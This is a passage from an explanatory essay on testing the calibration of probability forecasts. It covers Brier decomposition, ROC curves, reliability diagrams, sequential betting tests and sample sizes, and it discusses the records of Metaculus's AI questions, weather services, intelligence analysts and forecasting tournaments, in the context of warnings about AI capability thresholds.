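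Forecasters A, B and C from the first section all faced 100 cases with a base rate of 40%, so their base-rate uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. A said 40% every time, so A's calibration and discrimination terms are both zero. B's groups had frequencies of 20% and 60%, each 20 points from the base rate, so B's discrimination is 0.2² = 0.04. C sorted the cases in the same way and has the same discrimination. But C said 10% where the frequency was 20% and 90% where it was 60%, so C's calibration term is the average of 0.1² and 0.3², which is 0.05.

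| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Base-rate uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| B | 0 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

C's overconfidence worsens the score slightly more than C's knowledge improves it, so C finishes behind A, who knew only the base rate, and does no better than someone who says 50% every time. The logarithmic score penalizes C more heavily: A gets 0.67, B 0.59 and C 0.76, while a constant 50% would get 0.69. Gneiting and Resin (2022), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, combine the terms in one ratio, discrimination minus miscalibration, divided by uncertainty. The ratio is zero for A, −4% for C and only about 17% for B, even though B made the best possible use of the information.

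The solar flare comparison contains a real case much like A and C. Dimitriadis and colleagues compared four institutions' forecasts for 2016 and 2017, which gave the probability of a flare above a certain strength on the next day. Base-rate uncertainty was 0.211 for all four institutions.

| Source of the forecast | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOAA, United States | 0.006 | 0.073 | 0.144 |
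| Royal Observatory, Belgium | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.172 |
| Korean Space Weather Agency | 0.007 | 0.035 | 0.184 |
| Trinity College Dublin | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.193 |

Dublin came last, although its forecasts separated flare days from quiet days better than the Korean ones did. The whole deficit came from miscalibration, and removing that term from both scores would put Dublin ahead, at 0.159 against 0.177 for the Korean agency. Someone choosing between them for future use might therefore prefer Dublin, if its errors were stable enough to correct.

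Murphy's formula is exact only if forecasters use a limited set of values, such as multiples of ten. If every forecast is different, evaluators have to group similar ones, and the terms no longer add up exactly. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) avoid choosing the groups by hand. They replace the original forecasts with the best-fitting probabilities that never fall as the original forecasts rise. Miscalibration is then how much this replacement improves the score, and discrimination is how much the corrected forecasts beat a constant forecast of the base rate. This method works for any proper score, but the correction uses outcomes that nobody knew at the time of the forecasts.

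Forecasts can also be corrected using only past outcomes. *Calibeating* (2022) presents a procedure that follows another forecaster and, in the long run, beats her Brier score by at least her miscalibration. It basically works by looking up how often the event happened on earlier occasions when she gave the same number. Applied to a long series of forecasts like C's, it would lower the score from 0.25 towards B's 0.20.

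### The ROC curve

Many researchers measure discrimination with the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which converts forecasts into yes-or-no alarms. If someone raises an alarm whenever B's forecast exceeds 50%, the alarms cover 30 of the 40 events, a hit rate of 75%, and 20 of the 60 non-events, a false alarm rate of 33%. A cut-off above 60% produces no alarms, and a cut-off below 20% produces one for every case. The ROC curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate at every cut-off and joins the points. B's curve runs from the bottom left corner to the point with a 33% false alarm rate and a 75% hit rate, then to the top right corner.

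The area under this curve is 0.71. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen event received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen non-event, with ties counting as half. In the pair counts from the first section, B ranked 1,200 of the 2,400 pairs correctly and tied 1,000, which gives (1,200 + 500) / 2,400 = 0.71. Perfect sorting gives an area of 1, and A, who ties every pair, gets 0.5.

C also has an area of 0.71, because the area depends only on the order of the forecasts. B could divide every number by ten, saying 2% and 6% instead of 20% and 60%, and keep the same area while telling people that a serious danger was negligible. A high area therefore doesn't show that events given a 40% warning happen about 40% of the time.

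Dimitriadis and colleagues summarise the statistician David Hand's objection to using the area under the ROC curve to measure discrimination. He objects that it assumes a different trade-off between false alarms and missed events for each forecaster, depending on the forecasts themselves. That makes it a poor way to rank forecasters whose users would all make the same trade-off. Dimitriadis and colleagues prefer the discrimination term of the Brier score, which also ignores miscalibration but scores every forecaster by the same rule. The area is still a useful quick check of whether a forecaster can separate events from non-events at all.

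### The hedger

A forecaster who wants to look calibrated can stay close to the base rate. Guthrie and Franck call such a forecaster a hedger. The hedgers in their simulations divided the log odds of every forecast by four, which turns 80% into 59%. A hedger's cautious numbers will be about right if she knows little about individual cases. If she knows a lot, events to which she gives 59% will happen much more often than that, but a short record may not show the difference. In the simulations, hedgers with poor information looked well calibrated when the samples were small.

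Some measures of calibration favour the hedger. Expected calibration error, which is common in machine learning, is the average absolute gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) points out that a constant forecast of the base rate gets a lower error than honest forecasts do, on this measure and on every other that was then known. This happens because observed frequencies vary by chance, and they vary more in smaller groups. Suppose 50 of 100 new cases have a true chance of 20% and the other 50 have a true chance of 60%. B reports both correctly, while A forecasts 40% for every case. B's groups have only 50 cases each, so the observed frequencies will miss B's forecasts by about 5 points on average. A's single group has 100 cases, so its observed frequency will miss 40% by only about 3.6 points. B's measured error is therefore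 larger, even though B's forecasts are correct and more informative.

*Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024) reports that forecasters can also lower their expected calibration error by taking past results into account and giving probabilities they don't believe. For instance, a forecaster has said 40% nine times, and the event has happened three times. She is certain that the next event will happen. If she says 40% again, her record will show four events in ten forecasts and look perfectly calibrated. The Brier penalty for that last forecast would be 0.36, compared with zero if she had said 100%.

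*Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) adds that a forecaster who knows nothing about how the events arise can still achieve long-run calibration with a randomised strategy. *Calibeating* concludes that people looking for expertise should judge forecasters by the Brier score instead of by calibration alone. That is sound advice for choosing between forecasters, but calibration is still worth checking separately, because someone deciding whether to act on a 60% warning needs to know how often the event followed past 60% warnings.

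A proper score discourages hedging, but the penalty is small in the middle of the scale. Someone who believes 60% and says 50% expects to score only 0.01 worse, which may seem acceptable if it avoids blame. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) describes meteorologists who regularly kept their thunderstorm forecasts below 30%. When the researchers broke the score down by the probability at which a user would act, the official forecasts did unusually badly for users who would act at 28%. Users who needed a higher probability before acting would hardly ever have received one.

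Boldness-recalibration, the method that Guthrie and Franck propose, tries to undo excessive caution. Boldness here means the standard deviation of the forecasts, whatever the outcomes. The method changes every forecast by the same rule:

new odds = *δ* × (old odds)^*γ*.

This resembles the extremising formula in the previous section. A *γ* above 1 pushes forecasts apart, and *δ* shifts them all up or down. Guthrie and Franck ask whether a forecaster's record is better explained by her probabilities being right as they stand or by their needing this kind of adjustment. Starting from even odds between the two, they calculate the probability that the forecasts are calibrated. They then choose the *δ* and *γ* that spread the forecasts as widely as possible while keeping that probability at or above a set level, such as 95%.

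Guthrie and Franck tried this on forecasts by the website FiveThirtyEight for all 868 regular-season National Hockey League games in 2020–21. The home team won 53% of the games. The original forecasts of a home win ranged from 26% to 78% and had a 99% probability of being calibrated. Accepting a 95% probability of calibration widened the range to 10–91%. Guthrie and Franck also tested random numbers drawn from nearly the same range as the original forecasts. These had almost no probability of being calibrated, and the adjustment that made them as calibrated as possible narrowed their range to 51–56%. The method therefore doesn't favor bold forecasts that aren't based on knowledge of the games.

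With the wider range, FiveThirtyEight's Brier score improved only from 0.236 to 0.233, when a constant 53% would have scored 0.249. The area under the ROC curve stayed at 0.65 because the adjustment didn't change the order of the forecasts. Guthrie and Franck also chose the adjustment and measured the improvement on the same games, so the improvement might not carry over to another season. With even starting odds, their formula cannot give a probability above *n*/(*n* + 1) that a set of *n* forecasts is calibrated, so nobody with fewer than 19 settled questions can reach 95%, however good the forecasts. Few people who issue warnings about AI capability thresholds will have that many settled questions.

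### Choosing which forecasts to count

An evaluator interested in mid-range warnings can legitimately test one forecaster's calibration using only the forecasts between 20% and 80%. Calibration is a separate claim about each stated probability, so discarding the 5% forecasts does not change how often the 40% forecasts should come true. Lerch and colleagues confirm that grouping cases by the forecast causes no difficulty in theory. The evaluator should fix the limits before seeing the outcomes so that she cannot move them to exclude a group with poor calibration.

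Ranking forecasters in this way is unfair because each forecaster's own probabilities determine which questions count. Suppose half the questions in a set have a true chance of 50% and the other half 90%. An expert reports both chances correctly, while a novice says 70% for everything. Both are calibrated, and over all the questions the expert wins with an expected score of 0.17 against the novice's 0.21. If only forecasts between 20% and 80% count, the novice still scores 0.21, but the expert looks worse at 0.25 because her 90% forecasts on the easier questions are excluded.

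Comparing the two only on questions where both gave a mid-range forecast restores the right order, with 0.25 for the expert and 0.29 for the novice. This comparison still ignores the questions on which the expert knew most. It also gives forecasters who know the rule an incentive to misreport, since anyone who wants to avoid being scored on a 50% question can say 81% and have it removed. It is better to choose the questions by something the forecasters don't control, such as an earlier forecast by a third party, and then score every answer.

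The same problem arises if forecasters choose their own questions. *Can you cheat the Brier score?* (2018) stresses that Brier scores are comparable only if everyone forecasts the same events. In Hoessly's simulations, perfect forecasts had a median score of 0.168 on one set of medical risks, while forecasts that were ten percentage points too high had a better median, 0.064, on another set where the risks were generally closer to zero or one. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* suggests comparing a forecaster's score with the one she should expect if her own probabilities are right, which is the average of *q*(1 − *q*). C should expect 0.09 but gets 0.25, a clear sign of overconfidence. This comparison allows for easy questions, but it cannot rank forecasters, because a forecaster can match her expected score however high it is, as A does at 0.24.

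Selecting forecasts by outcome is a more serious mistake. After a disaster, people ask who saw it coming and look only at forecasts for events that happened. On the 40 events in the example, the average Brier scores are 0.36 for A, 0.28 for B and 0.21 for C, so C, the overconfident forecaster, now ranks first. A forecaster who always said 100% would have scored a perfect zero. B does better than C on the 60 non-events, scoring 0.15 against 0.28, but people who look only at disasters miss this.

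Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma. They simulated 10,000 observations of a quantity and compared a forecaster who made the best use of the available information with an "extremist" who added a large constant to the same forecasts. Over all observations, the extremist's mean squared error was about ten times as high, at 6.96 against 0.67. On the largest 5% of observations, the extremist's error was lower, at 1.61 against 2.12. They also explain that switching to a proper score doesn't solve the problem, because multiplying a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome makes it improper, and counting only the disasters gives everything else a weight of zero.

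Selecting cases by outcome can also make a calibrated forecaster look biased. B's 20% and 60% forecasts came true exactly as often as they should have, but B's forecasts averaged only 50% for the 40 events, which looks too low, and 33% for the 60 non-events, which looks too high. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, gives an example from supermarkets. Any product that sold nothing on a given day must have had a forecast that was too high, because nobody can predict negative sales. Tichy advises grouping cases by what the forecaster predicted and then checking what happened.

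The ROC curve also groups cases by outcome, but it always compares events with non-events. A forecaster who says 100% every time gets an area under the curve of 0.5, no better than chance, because her forecasts for events and non-events are all tied.

Lerch and colleagues recall the Italian scientists who were tried for failing to warn the public before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. A court sentenced them to six years in prison in 2012, and they were not acquitted until 2014 or later. Anyone who expects to be judged only after a catastrophe has good reason to exaggerate every warning. Reviewers of warnings about AI models would create the same incentive if they examined only the models that turned out to be dangerous. They can avoid this by choosing models on grounds known in advance, such as early test results, and by counting warnings about models that turned out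 not to be dangerous.

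## Testing calibration in the middle of the scale

Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster's probabilities rarely match the observed frequencies exactly. If she gives a 50% chance to each of 20 independent events, the probability that exactly ten happen is only 18%. Testing her calibration therefore means checking whether the gap between her probabilities and the observed frequencies is larger than luck would produce, and luck produces large gaps in the middle of the scale.

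### Reliability diagrams and bins

A reliability diagram plots observed frequency against stated probability. Perfectly calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean the probabilities were too high, and points above it mean they were too low. When most forecasts have different values, evaluators usually divide the scale into bins and plot each bin's observed frequency against its average forecast.

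Suppose an analyst issues ten warnings. The events she rated at 28%, 42%, 52%, 58% and 74% happen, and those she rated at 22%, 34%, 36%, 48% and 68% do not.

| Bin width | Bin | Warnings | Average forecast | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 20–40% | 4 | 30% | 25% |
| 20 points | 40–60% | 4 | 50% | 75% |
| 20 points | 60–80% | 2 | 71% | 50% |
| 30 points | 20–50% | 6 | 35% | 33% |
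| 30 points | 50–80% | 4 | 63% | 75% |

Both diagrams use the same ten warnings. With the narrower bins, she seems to badly underestimate the events near 50% and to overestimate those near 70%. With the wider bins, she seems well calibrated at the lower end and a little too cautious at the upper end.

Larger records have the same problem. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021), in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, plotted a reliability diagram of 92 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, the capital of Niger. The diagram changed drastically depending on whether they used 9, 10 or 11 bins of equal width. Putting equal numbers of forecasts in each bin doesn't reliably help, because many forecasts may share the value at the boundary between two bins.

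The Hosmer–Lemeshow test, popular in medicine, turns a binned record into a single number. For each bin, the evaluator squares the difference between the observed and expected numbers of events and divides by the expected number. She does the same for non-events, then adds the results for all the bins. Forecaster C, whose 10% and 90% forecasts came true 20% and 60% of the time, gets a total of 55.6. A calibrated forecaster with two bins would exceed 6.0 only 5% of the time.

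C's forecasts have only two values, so nobody has to choose the bins. Henzi, Puke and colleagues (2022), in *A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test*, applied the test to predictions of credit card defaults in Taiwan, which did require a choice of bins. For one prediction method, the p-value (the probability of a mismatch at least as large if the forecasts are calibrated) ranged from 0 to 0.91 depending on the bins, so a researcher could have chosen the bins to get the result she wanted. Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions*, find this especially worrying when regulators want a common standard. A developer that tests its own warnings would have the same freedom unless somebody fixed the bins before anyone knew the outcomes.

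Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues also prove that if the bins become ever narrower while the number of forecasts in each stays limited, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster's measured error stays above zero, however long her record. With ten forecasts in a bin near 50%, chance alone produces a typical gap of 16 percentage points between the forecast probability and the observed frequency.

### Consistency bars

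Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams*, introduced consistency bars to show how large a gap luck could explain. In its simplest form, the procedure has four steps:

1. Assume that every stated probability is right.
2. Have a computer draw an outcome for each forecast, so that a 42% forecast becomes an event in 42% of draws.
3. Calculate the observed frequency in each bin.
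4. Repeat this thousands of times and draw a bar over the middle 90% of the results for each bin.

If the real frequency falls outside its bar, luck is an unlikely explanation. The bar for the analyst's four warnings between 40% and 60% runs from 0% to 100%, so no result in that bin could count against her. It is this wide because, if her probabilities are right, all four events will happen 6% of the time and none will happen another 6% of the time.

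Bars are more useful for Ebert's table of rain forecasts for Tampere. For the 34 days with a 70% forecast, the bar runs from 19 to 28 wet days, or 56% to 82%. It rained on only 16 of those days, so the forecasts were almost certainly too high. For the 19 days with a 40% forecast, the bar runs from 4 to 11 wet days. It rained on 4, at the edge of the bar, which could be due to luck.

A diagram with ten bins and 90% bars should have about one point outside its bar even if the forecaster is perfectly calibrated, so an evaluator who tries to explain a single such point is probably explaining noise.

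### Fitting a rising curve

Analysts who use consistency bars still have to choose the bins. CORP, the method that Dimitriadis and colleagues propose, determines the bins from the data by fitting the never-falling curve from the previous section with a procedure called "pool adjacent violators".

The evaluator sorts the forecasts from lowest to highest and looks at the outcomes in that order. Whenever the observed frequency falls from one group to the next, she merges the two groups and takes their average. For the analyst's ten warnings:

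- The 22% event didn't happen, so its frequency is 0%.
- The 28% event happened and the 34% event didn't. The frequency falls from 100% to 0%, so she merges them at 50%. The 36% event didn't happen either, so it joins them and the frequency becomes 33%.
- The 42% event happened and the 48% event didn't, so she merges them at 50%. This is above 33%, so the group stands.
- The 52% and 58% events happened but the 68% event didn't. She merges all three at 67%.
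- The 74% event happened, so its frequency is 100%.

The last column of the results table, which is for a different kind of plot, gives a running total of outcome (1 or 0) minus forecast.

| Forecast | Outcome | CORP frequency | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | 0 | 0% | −0.22 |
| 28% | 1 | 33% | 0.50 |
| 34% | 0 | 33% | 0.16 |
| 36% | 0 | 33% | −0.20 |
| 42% | 1 | 50% | 0.38 |
| 48% | 0 | 50% | −0.10 |
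| 52% | 1 | 67% | 0.38 |
| 58% | 1 | 67% | 0.80 |
| 68% | 0 | 67% | 0.12 |
| 74% | 1 | 100% | 0.38 |

The CORP curve stays fairly close to the diagonal from 28% to 68%. Its ends, at 0% and 100%, are based on one warning each, so they are very weak evidence. Replacing the analyst's forecasts with the CORP frequencies would improve her Brier score from 0.232 to 0.183, so her miscalibration term is about 0.05. This is not evidence that she is miscalibrated, because the curve always fits some of the chance variation in the outcomes. If all ten forecasts had been close to 50% and perfectly calibrated, the term would still have averaged about 0.07.

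CORP can also show that a forecaster's distinctions in the middle of the scale carry no information. One set of rain forecasts for Niamey came from the European weather centre's ensemble, which runs a weather model many times and gives the share of runs that produce rain. CORP assigned the same frequency, 48%, to every forecast from 40% to 81%, so on that record a forecast of 75% indicated no higher chance of rain than one of 45%. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.266, worse than the 0.244 from stating the base rate every day.

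Evaluators can add two kinds of band to a CORP diagram. Consistency bands lie around the diagonal and show where the curve would probably fall if the forecasts were calibrated. Confidence bands lie around the curve and show which true frequencies fit the data. For a warning system, confidence bands seem more useful, because they show how large the miscalibration could be even when the record contains no proof of it.

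The precision of CORP depends on how many different values forecasters use. Halving the typical error takes about four times as many forecasts if they use only a few values, and about eight times as many if every forecast is different. Asking experts to answer in multiples of ten therefore makes their record easier to test.

In simulations by Dimitriadis and colleagues, CORP came closer to the true curve than fixed bins did in nearly all cases. The exceptions were forecasts with almost no discrimination, for which a few wide bins did slightly better. In *Hierarchies of Calibration*, Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026) still recommend the CORP diagram. They also explain that a single diagram is enough for yes-or-no events, because many definitions of calibration that differ for other kinds of forecast are equivalent for these events.

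### Cumulative differences

*Plots of the cumulative differences between observed and expected values* (Tygert, 2020) avoids bins by plotting the running total in the last column of the table, divided by the number of forecasts. The line climbs where forecasts are too low and falls where they are too high. Its slope over any stretch of the scale estimates the average error there.

Forecaster C gives 50 cases a 10% chance and another 50 a 90% chance. In the 10% cases, ten events happen where the forecasts imply five, so the total rises to 5. In the 90% cases, 30 events happen instead of 45, so the total falls to −10. The slopes, +10 and −30 percentage points per case, are C's errors at the two forecast levels.

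Luck can also move the line away from zero. To allow for this, an evaluator divides the line's greatest distance from zero, measured in undivided totals, by the square root of the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over all the forecasts. For a calibrated forecaster with a long record, this ratio averages about 1.25 and exceeds 2.24 only 5% of the time. C's ratio is 10 divided by 3, or 3.3. The analyst's is 0.80 divided by 1.49, or 0.54, which gives no reason to doubt her calibration. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues also use the distance between the line's highest and lowest points, which detects errors that cancel each other out.

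Tygert simulated miscalibrated forecasts spread evenly across the scale. With 1,000 or more forecasts, both cumulative plots and ordinary diagrams worked well. With 100, the cumulative plot still showed roughly the right error below 20% and above 80%, but the data were too few to establish any error in between. The simulated error varied along the scale, so noise may not be the only reason the middle was less clear. Tygert also warns that random wandering can look like a trend over short stretches, so only long, steep slopes deserve much trust.

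### How many forecasts a test needs

If a forecaster correctly assigns probability *p* to each of *n* independent events, the observed frequency has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 20 forecasts of 50%, this is about 11 percentage points. The observed frequency will fall between about 28% and 72% in 95% of such records, so any frequency in that range is compatible with perfect calibration.

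An evaluator who wants to detect a particular error can work out the necessary number of forecasts in advance. The usual standard is a two-sided test that wrongly rejects a calibrated forecaster 5% of the time and detects the error 80% of the time. If the true rate is *r*, the number of forecasts is approximately

*n* = (1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.84√(*r*(1 − *r*)))² / (*r* − *p*)².

| Stated probability | True rate | Forecasts needed |
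|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 783 |
| 50% | 60% | 194 |
| 50% | 70% | 47 |
| 5% | 15% | 53 |
| 30% | 60% | 19 |
| 10% | 20% | 85 |
| 1% | 2% | 980 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 9,900 |

Detecting a ten-point error takes nearly four times as many forecasts at 50% as at 5%. Detecting that a probability is too low by a factor of two, however, takes more forecasts when the probability is small. It takes about 19 forecasts to show that events given a 30% probability happen 60% of the time, and about 980 to show that events given 1% happen 2% of the time. The formula is rough for the smallest numbers, but the error is too small to change this comparison.

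People who act on warnings often care more about the ratio between the stated and true probabilities than about the difference in percentage points, because doubling the chance of a disaster doubles the expected harm. A few dozen independent outcomes cannot show whether "50%" should have been "55%", but they can show that events a forecaster gives a 30% chance happen about 60% of the time. Detecting a similar twofold error in warnings of 0.1% would take thousands of cases.

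Testing a single forecaster's calibration takes 194 questions, while the previous section needed about 750 to show with the same reliability that a forecaster who says 60% is better than one who says 50%. Those two forecasters would have equal Brier scores if the event happened 55% of the time, so comparing them requires distinguishing 60% from 55%. The calibration test requires distinguishing 60% from 50%, a gap twice as large, which takes about a quarter as many questions.

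All 194 forecasts must also be at or near 50%. If an analyst spreads 200 warnings evenly over the multiples of ten from 20% to 80%, each value gets about 29, and the 95% band at 50% extends 18 points either way. Her average forecast is easier to check because it should fall within about 6 points of the overall observed frequency. An evaluator may therefore learn that she exaggerates long before learning where on the scale she does it. However, errors in opposite directions can cancel in that average, as C's partly did.

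### Questions that share a cause

These numbers assume that the outcomes are independent. If every pair of outcomes has the same correlation *ρ*, then *n* questions contain as much information about the frequency as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With 20 questions and a correlation of 0.3, this effective sample size is 20/6.7, or about 3. The correlation need not look dramatic. For two events with a 50% chance, it means that they turn out the same way 65% of the time instead of 50%. But the 95% band for 20 such forecasts grows from 22 points either way to 57, which covers the whole scale.

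Adding more questions of the same kind hardly helps, because the effective sample size approaches 1/*ρ* as *n* grows. A correlation of 0.3 limits it to 3.3, even with a million questions. Matching the 194 independent forecasts in the table would require a correlation below about 0.005. Warnings about successive versions of one model, or about several models that share training methods and tests, are probably much more strongly correlated than that.

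Warnings provide more information when they come from many unrelated groups. Suppose an evaluator collects 100 warnings and the correlation within a group is 0.3. If all 100 belong to one group, they provide about as much information as 3 independent warnings. If they form 20 unrelated groups of five, they provide as much as about 45. An evaluator should therefore prefer a few questions on each of many subjects to a long list about one model.

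The cumulative test can remain valid even when events are correlated. *Uniform reliability tests for forecasting systems with small lead time* (Bröcker, 2020) considers forecasters who learn each outcome before making the next forecast. If their probabilities are right given everything that came before, each outcome deviates from its forecast in a way that earlier outcomes don't predict, which keeps the test valid.

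The analyst in the first section issued 40% warnings about ten related models at once. If she had learned the first result before issuing the second warning, she could have put the other nine at nearly 0% or nearly 100%. Forecasters will often lack that chance, because earlier threshold warnings may still be unresolved when new ones are due. Bröcker expects tests of forecasts made under these conditions to need further assumptions about how the outcomes are related.

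### Testing as outcomes arrive

An evaluator who follows a forecaster over several years will want to check the record before the end. Unless she plans for these early checks, repeating an ordinary test makes her more likely to fail a well-calibrated forecaster. If she applies a 5% test at five evenly spaced points, a perfectly calibrated forecaster will fail at least once about 14% of the time, and if she keeps testing indefinitely, the forecaster will eventually fail.

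Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, point out that waiting to test a model also has a drawback, because errors in opposite directions may cancel. They describe a weather forecaster who plans to check a new model after one year. If the model errs in one direction for six months and in the other for the next six, the final test may find nothing.

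Their solution is to treat the test as a series of bets. A sceptic starts with $1 and bets against the forecaster's probability *p* by naming another probability, *q*. If the event happens, she multiplies her money by *q*/*p*. If it doesn't, she multiplies it by (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*). If *p* is right, her expected multiplier is

*p* × *q*/*p* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*) = 1,

so she cannot expect to make money from a calibrated forecaster, whatever *q* she chooses. Statisticians call the multiplier an e-value. A result known as Ville's inequality limits the chance that her money ever reaches $20 to 5%, so she can reject calibration as soon as it does, however often she has looked.

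For example, a forecaster issues a series of 40% warnings, and a sceptic thinks the true rate is 60%. Each event multiplies the sceptic's money by 1.5, and each non-event multiplies it by two thirds. One event and one non-event cancel, so she passes $20 once events outnumber non-events by eight. If the forecaster is right, the chance that she ever passes $20 is only 3.9%. If the sceptic is right, she passes it after 40 warnings on average.

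Being able to stop at any time somewhat reduces the test's power. A conventional one-sided test planned for 37 warnings would detect this error 80% of the time, but the bet would reach $20 within those 37 warnings only about 60% of the time. Unlike the conventional test, though, the betting can continue after the 37th warning.

She also has to bet in the right direction. If the true rate were 20%, a bet on 60% would lose money. Henzi and colleagues choose the bet by fitting a rising curve to earlier outcomes, as CORP does. For each new forecast they fit the curve twice, once as if the event happens and once as if it doesn't, and combine the two results into *q*. Their practical version had less power than the Hosmer–Lemeshow test in simulations, but it doesn't depend on a choice of bins.

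The sceptic can multiply her bets only if she learns each outcome before placing the next bet. Suppose she applies her 60% bet to the analyst's ten simultaneous 40% warnings. There is a 40% chance that all ten models have the dangerous ability, which would turn $1 into $58, so she would wrongly reject a reasonable analyst 40% of the time. Henzi and colleagues note that the average of several e-values is also an e-value, and this remains true when the outcomes are related. In the same case, averaging would turn her $1 into only $1.50. An evaluator of threshold warnings could therefore average the bets within each batch of simultaneous warnings and multiply the averages across batches, provided that each batch settles before forecasters issue the next.

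### Metaculus's 64 AI questions

The forecasting platform Metaculus (2023) analysed its record on AI questions in reply to a claim that its community's performance on them was "near chance". The analysis, published in May 2023 and edited in March 2024, covered 64 settled yes-or-no questions, with 10,497 forecasts from 2,052 users. The community's combined forecast had a Brier score of 0.207. Metaculus's own forecast, which gives more weight to users with better records and pushes the result closer to 0% or 100%, scored 0.182.

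To see what good calibration would look like on these questions, Metaculus simulated the outcomes many times, assuming that every event had exactly the probability the community gave it. Even then, the simulated score was worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. Metaculus also grouped the forecasts and drew a 50% confidence interval around each observed frequency. About half of the intervals crossed the diagonal, as expected from a calibrated community. Metaculus concluded that it could not claim perfect calibration but did not have enough information to claim poor calibration either.

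That conclusion is right, because a test on 64 questions can easily miss a serious error. Even if the community had said 50% on every question while the true rate was 60%, a standard test would have missed the error nearly two thirds of the time. The real forecasts were spread across the scale, so there were fewer at each value. The simulation also treats the questions as independent, though a general speed-up in AI could affect many of them. With a correlation of only 0.05 between questions, 64 of them give about as much information as 15 independent ones.

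Metaculus's argument is weaker when it treats 0.25, the score for always saying 50%, as the score of a forecaster who knows nothing. If fewer than about 29% of the questions had resolved as yes, someone who knew only that base rate could have matched the community's 0.207. A good score would be weak evidence about capability warnings anyway, because some of the questions were about laws, company strategy and research funding. Metaculus cautions that a good record across them doesn't guarantee accuracy on any particular AI question.

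The score also depends on when the evaluator reads the forecasts. In the discussion of *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, an earlier analysis from March 2023, the community's score on questions of all kinds was 0.126 when averaged over the time each question was open, but 0.092 when the question settled. A threshold warning is most useful early, so the average over time is the fairer test.

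Later work has not provided a decisive test. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, also from 2023, includes a separate set of questions answered by leading Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts. It found no evidence of bias and very weak evidence of underconfidence on the yes-or-no questions, but there were too few questions to judge bias by category. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analysed a survey of forecasts for a single year. *AI forecasting in 2026* draws on many more questions, but it examines how well AI systems forecast rather than how well calibrated people are about AI.

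## The records of weather forecasters, analysts, tournaments and language models

The 64 AI questions on Metaculus were too few to show whether anyone's mid-range probabilities were right. Weather services, intelligence analysts and forecasting tournaments have much longer records.

### Rain and severe storms

The US National Weather Service has published chances of rain since the 1960s. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, checked well over ten thousand forecasts that its staff had issued in Chicago over four years. The observed frequencies were close to the forecast probabilities across the whole scale, so when the forecast was 40%, it rained about 40% of the time. The forecasts for Tampere in Ebert's table were much less reliable.

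The US Storm Prediction Center publishes daily maps of the chance that a tornado, damaging wind or large hail will strike within 25 miles of each point. *Probabilistic Verification of Storm Prediction Center Convective Outlooks* (Herman, Nielsen and Schumacher, 2018) compared eight years of same-day maps with what happened. The maps improved on forecasts based only on long-run frequency, by the most for damaging wind and the least for tornadoes. The highest value on the maps is 60%, and most places on most days get far less than 20%, so even this large record has relatively few forecasts in the middle of the scale. The mid-range forecasts also come in clusters. Forecasters may give hundreds of neighbouring points a 30% chance because of one storm system, and if it fades, the event happens at none of them.

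### Intelligence analysts

In *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) compared 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports with the outcomes. The analysts discriminated very well between events that happened and events that did not. They were also well calibrated, and most of their calibration error was underconfidence. Events they called likely happened more often than their probabilities implied, and events they called unlikely happened less often. Senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones.

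The analysts were more underconfident in difficult forecasts and in those that mattered most to policy. If analysts are also underconfident when they warn about AI, a 65% warning on an important subject may understate the probability. Mandel and Barnes substantially reduced the error by recalibrating the forecasts. However, the analysts rarely gave probabilities between 40% and 60%, so their record is of little help in interpreting a 50% warning.

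### Forecasting tournaments

The Good Judgment Project recruited thousands of volunteers to answer questions about world politics in a tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Its best performers became known as superforecasters. A 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, summarised in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that superforecasters could tell events from non-events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

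Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) used 888,328 forecasts from the same project in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*. Rounding the forecasts to a few broad categories, such as those intelligence analysts use, consistently reduced their accuracy. The loss did not depend on forecasts near 0% or 100%, so the volunteers' finer distinctions in the rest of the scale were informative. The forecasts are weaker evidence than 888,328 separate outcomes would be, because many people answered the same few hundred questions and updated their answers repeatedly.

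Metaculus also has a good general record, but its community's overall Brier score does not show how often their 40% forecasts came true.

The forecasters with the best records work on many similar cases and quickly learn outcomes that are hard to dispute. A rain forecaster who issues two forecasts a day, a tenth of them near 50%, needs less than three years to collect the 194 cases required to detect a ten-point error. She learns each result within a day or so and can correct her habits as she goes. An analyst who issues four 50% warnings a year about AI models would need 48 years, even if the outcomes were independent and could all be determined.

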